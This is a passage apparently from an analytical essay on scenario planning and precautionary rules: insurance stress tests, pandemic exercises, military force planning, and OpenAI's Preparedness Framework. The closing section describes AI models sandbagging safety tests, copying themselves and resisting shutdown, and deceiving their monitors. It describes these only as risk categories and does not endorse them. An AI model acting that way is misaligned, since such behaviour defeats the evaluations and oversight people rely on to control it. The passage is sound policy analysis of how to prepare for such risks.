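The regulator chose the disasters and asked whether insurers would survive them. A reverse stress test instead starts by assuming the organization has failed and works back to what could have caused it. The Bank of England expects insurers to run reverse stress tests as part of their regular assessments of their own risks.

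Suppose an insurer has £500 million of capital and must hold at least £300 million, so it can lose at most £200 million. The worst storm its managers consider plausible would cause £210 million of claims, but a reinsurer would pay £90 million of that, leaving a loss of £120 million. The insurer would pass an ordinary stress test based on this storm. When the managers instead look for ways to lose more than £200 million, they notice that the same storm would be enough if the reinsurer could not pay.

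They then have to ask whether both could happen together. A storm that large would bring the reinsurer claims from many insurers at once, which would make it more likely to fail. The insurer could split the £90 million of cover equally between two reinsurers. If one failed, the loss would be £165 million, which the insurer could absorb.

Regulators can run the same exercise for a whole industry. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *RBNZ Reverse Stress Test demonstrates resilience of insurers and improves risk management* (2026) reports that life and health insurers would fall below their solvency requirements only after a combination of severe shocks. The central bank took this as a sign of resilience.

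The chance of two shocks happening together depends on how closely they are linked. If two unrelated shocks each have a 1% chance of happening this year, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. If the first shock raises the chance of the second to 30%, the chance of both is about 1 in 333. A pandemic, for instance, can both increase life insurance claims and reduce the value of insurers' investments. A reverse stress test is good at finding dangerous combinations, but planners still have to judge how likely each one is to decide which deserve attention.

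### Rehearsing a pandemic

An insurer can do much of a stress test on paper, but a health service needs a rehearsal to find out whether its people, plans and equipment would work together.

In October 2016, the British government held Exercise Cygnus, in which more than 900 people from central government, the health service and local emergency groups spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic. The exercise began in the seventh week of the pandemic, with the virus already widespread and a vaccine ordered but not yet available. In the scenario, up to half the population would fall ill and 200,000 to 400,000 people would die.

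The official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Local organizations' plans did not fit together, and nobody had a clear overview of them. Social care would have struggled to take in the patients hospitals needed to discharge.

In response, the government set up a program to improve readiness for pandemic influenza, and officials drafted emergency legislation. When Covid-19 arrived, that draft became the basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020, which Parliament passed within days. But preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal took staff away from the program. By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the 22 lessons from Cygnus, according to evidence given to the Covid-19 inquiry.

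Completing all 22 would still have left a gap, because the exercise began in week seven and officials never had to decide whether or how to stop the virus from spreading. Exercise Alice, a much smaller exercise held eight months before Cygnus, came closer to the problems of 2020. Health officials discussed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, and identified a need for better plans on protective equipment, contact tracing and quarantine. The government did not build the national capacity that scenario called for.

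Exercise Pegasus, held in the autumn of 2025, corrected the main design fault of Cygnus. Ministers, officials and local responders worked through the emergence of a disease, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit the harm after containment failed.

| | Cygnus, 2016 | Pegasus, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Seventh week of an influenza pandemic | Emergence of a disease |
| Main test | Coping with mass illness and death | Containing the disease, then coping with it |
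| Outcome | Found plans insufficient; led to draft emergency law and other work, much of it unfinished | Initial findings informed the March 2026 pandemic strategy |

Pegasus required participants to decide on travel, testing and restrictions while those decisions could still make a difference. But Cygnus also produced a sound list of faults, and the government didn't fix most of them. Whether Pegasus leads to more improvements depends on what officials do with its findings.

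### Scenarios that set the size of the armed forces

Defense planners use scenarios to decide how large a military to build, years before it might be needed. The US Department of Defense writes defense planning scenarios, which describe possible future wars, including the enemy, the place and the warning time. Planners work out how the United States would fight each war and what forces it would need. They compare those forces with the ones the country has or plans to buy, and cite the gap in budget debates.

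The clearest public example is Defense Secretary Les Aspin's *Report on the Bottom-Up Review* (1993), written just after the Cold War. It assumed that the United States might have to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time, and used attacks by Iraq and North Korea as illustrations.

| | Needed for one war | Needed for two | Planned force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army divisions | 4–5 | 8–10 | 10 active, plus reserves |
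| Air Force fighter wings | 10 | 20 | 20, including 7 in reserve |
| Aircraft carriers | 4–5 | 8–10 | 12, including 1 in reserve |

The fighter force follows directly from the scenario, but the Navy got more carriers than two wars required because it also had to keep ships overseas in peacetime.

Planning for two wars at once is less far-fetched than planning for the insurers' five disasters, because one war can make a second more likely. A hostile government may well wait to attack until American forces are busy elsewhere, whereas a hurricane does not make an earthquake more likely. Being able to fight both wars may also discourage the second enemy from attacking, in which case planning for the scenario will have helped prevent it.

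The department's new strategy in 2018 changed the assumption, calling for a force that could defeat one major power while deterring attacks elsewhere. China and Russia were much stronger than Iraq or North Korea, so a war with either could require more than the two wars in the earlier plans.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Defense Strategy* (2019) that the Defense Department's scenario work had not given its leaders timely and comprehensive analysis. The scenarios and their supporting data were so detailed, and took so long to build, that staff struggled to keep them current or explore many variations. When a scenario takes years to prepare, the threat it describes may have changed by the time it is finished.

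The GAO also found that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps mostly analyzed the forces they already planned to have and seldom tested their main assumptions. This is a serious flaw in a stress test, because if the Air Force studies only how well its planned aircraft would perform in a war, it may never discover that missiles, or fewer aircraft with more fuel tankers, would do better. The department also lacked a good way to compare options across the services, so it could not easily judge whether money for ships would do more good if the Army spent it.

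The GAO recommended keeping the scenarios up to date, requiring the services to examine a wider range of forces, and creating a way to analyze the military as a whole. The department agreed and later brought its policy office, cost analysts and the Joint Staff together in an Analysis Working Group to run the work.

Better analysis may not settle which scenario to use. In 2024 the Commission on the National Defense Strategy, a panel Congress had created, argued that a force built for one major war was too small. The panel wanted a force that could deal with simultaneous threats in several regions. Analysts can calculate what each force would require, but elected leaders have to decide how many wars the country should be ready to fight.

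### A test that missed the crash

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to support the American mortgage market, were still passing their regulator's stress test in 2008. That September, the government had to take control of them as mortgage losses mounted. The Treasury eventually put about $187 billion into them.

A 1992 law set a stress test that required each company to hold enough capital to survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses combined with a large change in interest rates. The companies also had to hold 30% more to allow for mistakes in management and operations.

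*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) traces the test's failure to give any warning to two main faults. First, the regulator estimated how often borrowers would default using old loans, and never updated the model with newer data. Lending standards fell sharply in the years before the crash, so the model became less accurate as the danger grew. The regulator had also written the model into a detailed public regulation, which made the model slow to change.

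Second, the scenario for house prices was too mild. It followed prices in Texas and neighboring states in the 1980s, which kept rising for a while before they fell. An early rise reduces the lender's losses. Suppose a family borrows $90,000 to buy a $100,000 house. If the price rises by 5% and then falls by 15%, the house is worth $89,250, and the lender loses almost nothing by selling it. If the price falls by 25% from the start, the house is worth $75,000, and the lender loses $15,000 plus the cost of the sale.

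Passing such a test may be worse than having no test, because it gives regulators and investors a reason to stop worrying. The 2026 insurance exercise and Lloyd's trial of new cyber scenarios avoid parts of this problem. Insurers cannot arrange their business to suit a scenario they haven't seen, and Lloyd's can discover that a scenario is outdated by running another beside it. Neither precaution helps if everyone involved shares the same wrong belief, as many people did about American house prices.

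Stress tests did better a few months later. In early 2009 the Federal Reserve and other regulators tested the 19 largest American bank holding companies against a deeper recession than most forecasters expected. They published each bank's results and told ten banks to raise a total of $75 billion in capital. The Treasury promised to supply the money if private investors would not, so the regulators could risk reporting bad news. Their scenario was not especially harsh, since it assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009 and the actual figure was 9.3%. But most of the ten banks raised the capital from private investors within months, which left them better able to absorb the losses that followed.

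## Precautionary rules: acting without a probability

After a stress test finds a weakness, planners need some idea of the odds to decide how much a fix is worth, but sometimes nobody can estimate them. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that can't be measured. Law professor Cass Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) uses "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where people know what might happen but not how likely it is. Precautionary rules guide planners in these cases. They appear in environmental treaties, safety law, and some AI developers' promises to halt work on a model they can't make safe.

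### Three rules

Under the maximin rule, a planner finds the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated it with a choice between two gambles. In one, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the other, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. A planner using maximin would pick the second, as would most people who knew nothing about the odds.

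Maximin leads to strange choices when the worst outcomes are mild. In one of Sunstein's examples, it requires a country to ban a new technology that, compared with a ban, would bring in $2 billion a year at best and cost $10 million a year at worst.

Gardiner therefore limited maximin to certain conditions, most of which came from the philosopher John Rawls's work on justice. Planners should follow it only if:

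- they have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes
- they care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees
- the options it rejects could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept
- the threat is realistic.

Sunstein's catastrophic harm precautionary principle is a similar rule, which calls for special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for it: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected loss from a true catastrophe, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and the probability of a catastrophe is sometimes unknown.

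Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called the unrestricted rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, but found it attractive under any of four conditions:

- The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
- The worst case is highly improbable, but so bad that its expected loss may still justify the precaution.
- Very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

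Under the first two conditions, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits could justify the precaution without any special rule. For the last condition, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and what the planner would give up to avoid it.

British safety law uses a different rule, "as low as reasonably practicable," or ALARP. In a 1949 case about a miner killed when an unsupported mine roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer can refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

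In *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not be. Inspectors settle most cases between these extremes by asking whether the employer follows the industry's accepted good practice, which can be less strict than the best anyone has achieved.

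For new technologies and major hazards, accepted practice may not exist, and employers may have to compare costs with benefits directly. No formula determines when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but HSE records rules of thumb from a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. Inspectors ignore whether a company can afford a precaution, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*.

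### One decision under all three rules

Suppose that a chemical plant might explode at some point in its remaining life. The owner could carry on as before, install a £20 million safety system that would cut the damage from £1 billion to £200 million, or close the plant and give up £200 million in benefits. This table shows the total loss in each case, in millions of pounds, including a money value for deaths and injuries:

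| Option | No explosion | Explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 1,000 |
| Install the safety system | 20 | 220 |
| Close the plant | 200 | 200 |

Under maximin, the owner would close the plant, because a loss of £200 million is slightly better than a loss of £220 million. Under Gardiner's version, the owner would install the safety system, which costs only £20 million and improves the worst case by £780 million compared with doing nothing. Closing the plant would improve the worst case by only another £20 million and cost an additional £180 million if there is no explosion, which is too much for an owner to "care little" about. Sunstein's two questions also lead to installing the system.

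What ALARP requires depends on how likely the explosion is. If the chance is 1%, the system's expected benefit is 1% of £800 million, or £8 million. The system costs 2.5 times that, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it, but ALARP with a factor of three requires it. Closing the plant as well would cost £180 million for an additional expected benefit of £2 million, which is grossly disproportionate by any of the rules of thumb. If the chance of an explosion is only 0.1%, the system costs 25 times its expected benefit, and the owner may carry on without it.

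| Chance of explosion | Maximin | Gardiner's version | ALARP, factor of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Close | Install | Install, unless the owner can show gross disproportion |
| 1% | Close | Does not apply | Install |
| 0.1% | Close | Does not apply | Carry on |

When Gardiner's version does not apply, the owner could go back to the break-even probability, 2.5% here, and would carry on in both cases. Oddly, an owner who has no idea of the odds must install the system, but would not have to after paying for a study that put the chance at 1%. This gives opponents of a precaution a reason to produce an estimate, and supporters a reason to argue that no estimate is reliable.

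ALARP avoids this because it applies whether or not anyone has good figures. It is precautionary in that it puts the burden of proof on the owner.

### When precautions are dangerous too

The main objection to precautionary rules is that the precaution may itself cause grave harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, considered a strong version that requires regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He called it "literally paralyzing," because in the cases that matter every choice creates some risk, including doing nothing.

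A rule against any step that might kill people would forbid both vaccinating health workers against smallpox in advance and leaving them unvaccinated. Vaccination would have killed some people, and leaving the workers unprotected could have led to many more deaths in an attack. Safety equipment can also create danger, on a smaller scale, and ONR tells its inspectors to consider what would happen if a safety device activated by mistake.

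Maximin is less vulnerable to this objection because it compares options, and one usually has a less severe worst case than the others. But with enough imagination, people can see how any option could lead to catastrophe. Allowing a new kind of genetic engineering might lead to a deadly pandemic, and banning it might leave the world without a vaccine for one. If the two worst cases are equally bad, maximin gives no basis for choosing between the options.

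This is why Gardiner required a threat to be realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster finds that scholars who disagree about almost everything else in the debate agree on this condition. But the condition reintroduces probability because, as Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged how likely it is. British officials make the same kind of judgment when they decide which version of a disaster is the reasonable worst case.

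Gardiner's other conditions also prevent paralysis, by restricting the rule to cases where precaution costs little. Critics answer that this makes the rule trivial, since everyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions because the world economy could manage the large costs of stabilizing emissions. Sunstein replied that a government trying to eliminate the worst case would have to raise energy prices so much that unemployment and poverty would increase. Gardiner also applied the rule to genetically modified crops, an example Sunstein now considers badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution* expresses doubt that any single rule could capture what careful people do, and offers several practices from navigation instead.

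Some economists object more fundamentally that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects this objection when the odds are truly unknown. Refusing to accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, whatever the benefit, would be extreme, but a planner without a probability can't know the chance is that small.

Such complete ignorance is rare, however. Regulators can often at least estimate a range, and that may be enough to make a decision. If a regulation would cost $100 million and bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it without asking which figure is most likely.

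ALARP deals with the objection by weighing every precaution against its cost, but the weighing can still go wrong. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers accepted a taskforce's finding that a culture of risk aversion had stretched ALARP beyond what was proportionate. One example was the regulator's target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's yearly radiation dose from a nuclear site, less than 1% of the 2.6 millisieverts an average person in the UK receives from all sources. Ministers said the target led regulators to impose expensive upgrades with no health benefit. Excessive caution about radiation can also add to the risks of climate change, because slower construction delays low-carbon electricity.

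Lawyers disagree about whether the test should favor safety so heavily. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes a 2011 judgment in the UK's highest court that called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the law. In November 2025 the taskforce proposed a test of what is proportionate, almost identical to one that Nail's law firm had submitted. In March 2026 the government chose instead to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, and aimed to finalize any changes by the end of the year. A definition would make decisions more predictable, but lawmakers would still have to choose how far costs may exceed benefits.

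### The 1976 swine flu program

Early in 1976 a new influenza virus spread among soldiers at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. It resembled viruses found in pigs, which scientists linked to the 1918 pandemic. Nobody knew whether it would spread beyond the base.

The US government had the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg investigate what happened next, and they published their account as *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). The experts they interviewed had privately put the chance of a pandemic at about 2% to 20%, but did not give decision-makers those figures. The warnings then became more alarming as they reached more senior officials. David Mathews, the health secretary, told the White House budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, argued that the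 government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths.

In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against claims for injuries, so Congress made the federal government liable. Vaccination began in October, and about 45 million people, a fifth of the population, received the vaccine within ten weeks.

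Then doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Officials suspended the program in December, and the pandemic never came. The vaccine had caused roughly one additional case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all, and about 30 vaccinated people with the syndrome died.

The program did only harm, but it may not have been a bad gamble. The influenza pandemic of 1957 killed about 116,000 Americans. A fifth of the population received the vaccine. If a similar pandemic had arrived and the vaccine had protected 70% of those people, the program would have saved about 16,000 lives. Even if the chance of such a pandemic was only 2%, the expected saving was more than 300 lives, about ten times the number who died with the syndrome.

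That calculation compares mass vaccination only with doing nothing, but the government had another option. Neustadt and Fineberg's main lesson was that making a vaccine and giving it to people are separate decisions. Officials could have ordered the vaccine in March, stored it, and started vaccinating only if the virus appeared somewhere else. Instead, they made both decisions at once and never set out what evidence would lead them to reconsider.

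Waiting was also risky because influenza spreads quickly, and a program that needed ten weeks to reach a fifth of the population might have been too slow if it had begun after a second outbreak. But officials could have reduced that delay by sending doses to local clinics in advance and agreeing on the signal to begin.

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends a similar approach to harms that can't be undone, in which regulators who lack information about a harm pay for an "option" to prevent it later. A government that stores a vaccine has such an option. It can discard the doses if the threat fades, but it can't reverse vaccinations it has already given.

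### The one percent doctrine

In the autumn of 2001, American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. Drawing on interviews with officials, the journalist Ron Suskind reports in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response."

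Unlike maximin, this rule starts with a probability and then discards it. Mueller and Stewart put the cost of a nuclear bomb in central New York at $5 trillion. A 1% chance of that loss justifies spending up to $50 billion to remove the danger, but treating it as a certainty would justify spending 100 times as much.

The doctrine also can't guide a decision when the response is itself dangerous. Suskind argued that the same thinking shaped the decision to invade Iraq in 2003. American inspectors later found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction there. If there had been a 1% chance that Iraq would give terrorists such a weapon, and a 1% chance that an invasion would lead to an equally terrible attack, an official who treated both as certain would have had to both invade and stay out. Sunstein made this criticism in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) and argued that officials must consider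 the worst cases of war as well as those of inaction.

Even so, a 1% chance of a nuclear attack is a good reason to act quickly. The CIA's director, George Tenet, flew to Pakistan to press its president for a proper investigation of the scientists. Such a trip would be worthwhile at odds far below 1%, because it takes little effort and its purpose is to gather information, but an invasion needs much better evidence.

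### Funds that open on a finding of threat

The United States also has a precautionary rule for buying drugs and vaccines against terrorist weapons. Companies have little reason to develop a treatment for, say, anthrax, because the government may be their only customer. Under the Project BioShield Act of 2004, Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to guarantee a market.

Before the government can spend the money, the Department of Homeland Security must issue a material threat determination, a finding that a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent threatens the US population seriously enough to affect national security. The department can describe a plausible attack and estimate how many people it would expose, but the law does not require the department to state a probability. The Department of Health and Human Services must then decide whether the country needs a countermeasure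 and whether a suitable product exists or is far enough along in development to buy.

This arrangement separates some of the decisions that officials combined in 1976. A finding of threat makes the fund available, but officials don't have to buy a vaccine or use one they have bought. The government can also act on smallpox or anthrax without first settling how likely terrorists are to use them.

But a finding that two agents are material threats doesn't show which deserves the next $100 million. Officials still have to compare them, and without probabilities they can easily favor the one with the more frightening scenario or the more advanced product. A finding doesn't guarantee a product, either. In 2004 the government agreed to pay the company VaxGen $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, but VaxGen ran into technical problems and the government canceled the contract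 two years later.

The process also begins with an agent that somebody can name. It is much less useful against a disease that nobody has seen yet.

### Preparing for Disease X

In 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X" to its list of research priorities. The name stands for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen that scientists don't yet know to be dangerous to people. Planners can't stockpile a vaccine for it or give a probability to each of the many viruses that might cause it.

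WHO's answer is to prepare for families of pathogens. For a framework it published in 2024, more than 200 scientists assessed 28 families of viruses and one group of bacteria, covering 1,652 pathogens. They considered how each family spreads, how severe its diseases are, and what vaccines, tests and treatments already exist. They also chose prototype pathogens that researchers can study to learn how to deal with the rest of a family.

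Covid-19 had already shown how this can work. Scientists studying MERS had found a way to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. When Chinese scientists published the new coronavirus's genetic sequence in January 2020, American researchers used the same method on its spike protein. The first volunteer received the resulting vaccine about nine weeks later.

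Research on a virus family is useful even if an unexpected member of that family causes the next pandemic, but less so if the pandemic comes from an unstudied family. WHO therefore encourages research on whole families, including members that have caused little disease so far, instead of concentrating on the few viruses behind recent outbreaks.

Other preparations depend even less on the pathogen. Hospitals and universities can agree in advance on how to run clinical trials in an emergency, and laboratories can practice developing tests quickly. The UK government suggests that charities prepare to help with vaccination and practical care, and advises businesses to plan for long staff absences and interruptions to international supplies. A company could also use such a plan after a flood or during a war that closed a shipping route.

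These steps come close to meeting Gardiner's conditions. They cost little compared with a pandemic, and a government can stop or change them if they turn out to be unnecessary. But researchers who collect unknown viruses from animals, or alter viruses in a laboratory to see whether they become more dangerous, could start the outbreak they want to prevent, and no one could reverse that. Vaccine factories are safer but much more expensive. Glennerster and colleagues' program would cost $60 billion before the first dose, so its supporters can't justify it without an estimate of how often pandemics happen.

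## How AI developers and laws decide which scenarios to prepare for

Developers of frontier AI have much the same problem as planners for Disease X. No AI model has yet caused thousands of deaths, so developers have no past cases to count. Each company therefore bases its preparedness framework on a list of harms it chose in advance, and a harm that is not on the list may get no test or safeguard.

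### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The September 11, 2001 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people, would meet this threshold, but the 2005 London bombings, which killed 52 people and cost about $5 billion by Mueller and Stewart's estimate, would not. OpenAI set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it deals with smaller harms through other policies.

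OpenAI tracks a capability, meaning something a model can do, if the risk it creates passes all five of these tests:

- Plausible: someone can trace a chain of causes from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the capability whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible version of the threat would cause severe harm, as defined above.
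- Net new: without frontier AI, people could not cause the same harm at that scale, at that cost or with so little skill, using tools such as those available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or nothing feasible could put it right.

The British risk assessment first excludes risks that are too unlikely. OpenAI's criteria exclude harms that are too small, too familiar or too easy to repair, but set no minimum probability.

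The fourth test uses a fixed date so that it catches gradual change. Suppose a novice with the tools of 2021 has a 1% chance of making a certain weapon, and each of five successive models raises that chance by half. Each model looks like a modest increase over the one before, but the fifth brings the chance to 7.6%, up from 1% in 2021.

### Tracked Categories, Research Categories and thresholds

Three groups of capabilities passed the tests in 2025 and became what OpenAI calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). For each category, OpenAI writes a threat model that describes how the harm could come about and sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical if it could create an unprecedented kind of danger.

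| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can run the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
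| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do harm inside the company. In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards would be enough at the Critical level, so its rule was to halt further development until it had. Settling this became urgent in 2026, when a model called Astra reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. By then the company had promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework.

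Research Categories hold capabilities that might lead to severe harm but don't meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI listed five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction
- sandbagging, or doing worse on a safety test than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies itself, resists shutdown and gathers resources
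- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or programs that monitor it
- nuclear and radiological capabilities.

For risk categories that it researches but does not track, OpenAI promised to develop the threat models further, invest in ways to measure the capabilities, and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, approves the threat models for Tracked Categories and reviews the research on the other categories. The group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

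### Four scenarios put through the tests

The first three placements in the table below are OpenAI's own. OpenAI did not publish its answers to each test, so the answers shown are an interpretation of its definitions. The placement of economic disruption is also an interpretation, because OpenAI's framework does not discuss it.

| Test | Novice makes a known biological weapon | Model replicates on its own | Mass persuasion | Gradual economic disruption |
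|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes | Not well enough yet | Partly | Hardly, by testing a model |
| Severe | Yes | Possibly | Doubtful | Possibly |
| Net new | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Possibly | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Placement | Tracked (OpenAI) | Research (OpenAI) | Outside the framework (OpenAI) | Outside the framework (inferred) |

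The case for preparing is easiest to make for biological weapons. In 2021 a person with basic training would have needed expert help to make one, a successful attack could kill thousands, and the harm would be irreversible. OpenAI can also test whether a model could help someone make such a weapon. Its evaluations cover five stages, from the first idea and the acquisition of materials to the weapon's release, and include questions about how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong.

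Autonomous replication is harder to classify. One can easily describe a model that copies itself to rented computers, pays for them with stolen money and commits crimes to keep going, but it is much harder to establish how this would lead to thousands of deaths, or which test result would show that a model was close to doing it. An earlier version of OpenAI's framework tracked autonomous replication as part of a category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI moved it to the research list in 2025 because its threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature," and added that it could qualify for tracking later.

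Persuasion had also been a tracked category, but OpenAI removed it from the framework. The company said persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, above all its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labeling AI-generated content. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists alternative measures, including investigating influence operations and restricting the use of OpenAI's products for political campaigning and lobbying.

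The severity test is hard to apply to persuasion because the harm is hard to trace. If false rumors spread by AI led people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic, thousands could die, but nobody could easily show how many of them would have refused it anyway. Persuasion may also fail the fourth test, since governments ran propaganda campaigns long before 2021. But OpenAI's wording counts a harm as new if AI makes it possible at a greater scale or a lower cost, and a campaign that once needed hundreds of paid writers might now need two. One could have made a reasonable case for keeping persuasion on the list under the same tests.

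Gradual economic disruption could easily be large enough. If AI put two million Americans out of work for two years, and each lost $60,000 a year, the lost pay would total $240 billion. Some of that would be a gain to employers and customers, so economists would argue about how much of it to count as damage. The fifth test is harder to pass, because the losses would build up over years and a government could respond with benefits, retraining and taxes. A slow harm can still pass if nobody could repair it, so anyone who thinks AI could permanently remove most people's ability to earn a living would answer "yes" in the last column.

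British officials similarly distinguish acute from chronic risks, but they analyze the chronic ones separately. OpenAI's framework has no separate list for slow harms.

### A causal pathway instead of a probability

OpenAI's first test counts a danger as "plausible" if someone can identify a causal pathway to it, although the word usually suggests some judgment about probability. A danger might require five events in sequence. If each has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance. If each has a 1% chance, the whole sequence has a chance of one in 10 billion. Sensible reviewers would reject a danger that unlikely, but it still has a causal pathway, and the test sets no minimum probability.

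OpenAI has good reasons to leave out a probability. Nobody can estimate one by counting past cases, and OpenAI noted that a company may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. Thresholds also let OpenAI decide whether to strengthen its safeguards this year by testing the model it has, without estimating the chance that some future model will be able to help a novice make a weapon. Once a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI does consider how likely severe harm would be if it released the model with its safeguards in place.

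The drawback of a pathway test is that added detail makes a scenario more believable, so a team that has worked out every stage of a bioterrorist plot may find it more plausible than a vaguer danger that is more likely. A danger whose pathway nobody has yet worked out fails the test completely, and the framework has no equivalent of the line Kaplan and Garrick called "other," where such a danger would belong.

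### When a danger is too poorly understood to track

The second test, "measurable," is the most questionable of the five because it depends on what the company knows, not on how large the danger is. Two equally deadly capabilities could end up on different lists because researchers can measure one well but not the other.

OpenAI moved nuclear capabilities from the tracked list to the research list, even though few people doubt that a nuclear explosion would be severe, instantaneous and irremediable. It cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, and said that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so the company can't fully study the risk by itself. The barriers are a reason to think the danger is smaller, but the secrecy isn't, because it limits only what OpenAI can find out.

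If a model can sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests, its results for biology and cybersecurity may understate what it can do. Sandbagging, which OpenAI can't yet measure well enough to track, could therefore make its measurements of the capabilities it does track unreliable. OpenAI plans to respond by finding a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging, or else by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

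The measurability test still has a practical purpose. OpenAI's safeguards take effect when a model reaches a threshold, so without a usable test for a category, they would either never take effect or do so on a hunch. Testing also takes scarce experts' time, and spreading them across a dozen vaguely defined dangers could weaken the work on the three that the company understands best. OpenAI itself says that some capabilities need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, while others do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against the tracked ones.

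Research Categories are a reasonable answer if the research leads OpenAI to either track a capability or explain why not. The British assessment of 2019 could leave out a risk for lack of evidence, and the risk might then never attract the research that would supply it. OpenAI at least names the dangers it has set aside and commits to studying them, but it set no deadline for making that decision. A company that spent little on measuring a danger could keep it on the research list for years.

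*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticizes the list and also expresses moderate worry about where OpenAI set the thresholds. The worry is greatest for cybersecurity, the only category in which reaching High requires safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model that became a very capable AI researcher but remained a mediocre hacker could reach High for self-improvement, for which the framework requires only better security. OpenAI could meanwhile be using that model to help build the next one, which is one of the situations in which a misaligned model could do the most damage.

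AI self-improvement also shows how much judgment the tests leave to the company. OpenAI tracks it, even though faster AI research doesn't kill anyone directly, because new dangers might then appear faster than people could notice and control them. Long-range autonomy is also indirectly dangerous because it makes other harms easier to carry out, but it is only on the research list. OpenAI says self-improvement has more mature threat models and needs different evaluations. Another company could apply the same five tests and put both capabilities on the same list.

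### How Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic choose

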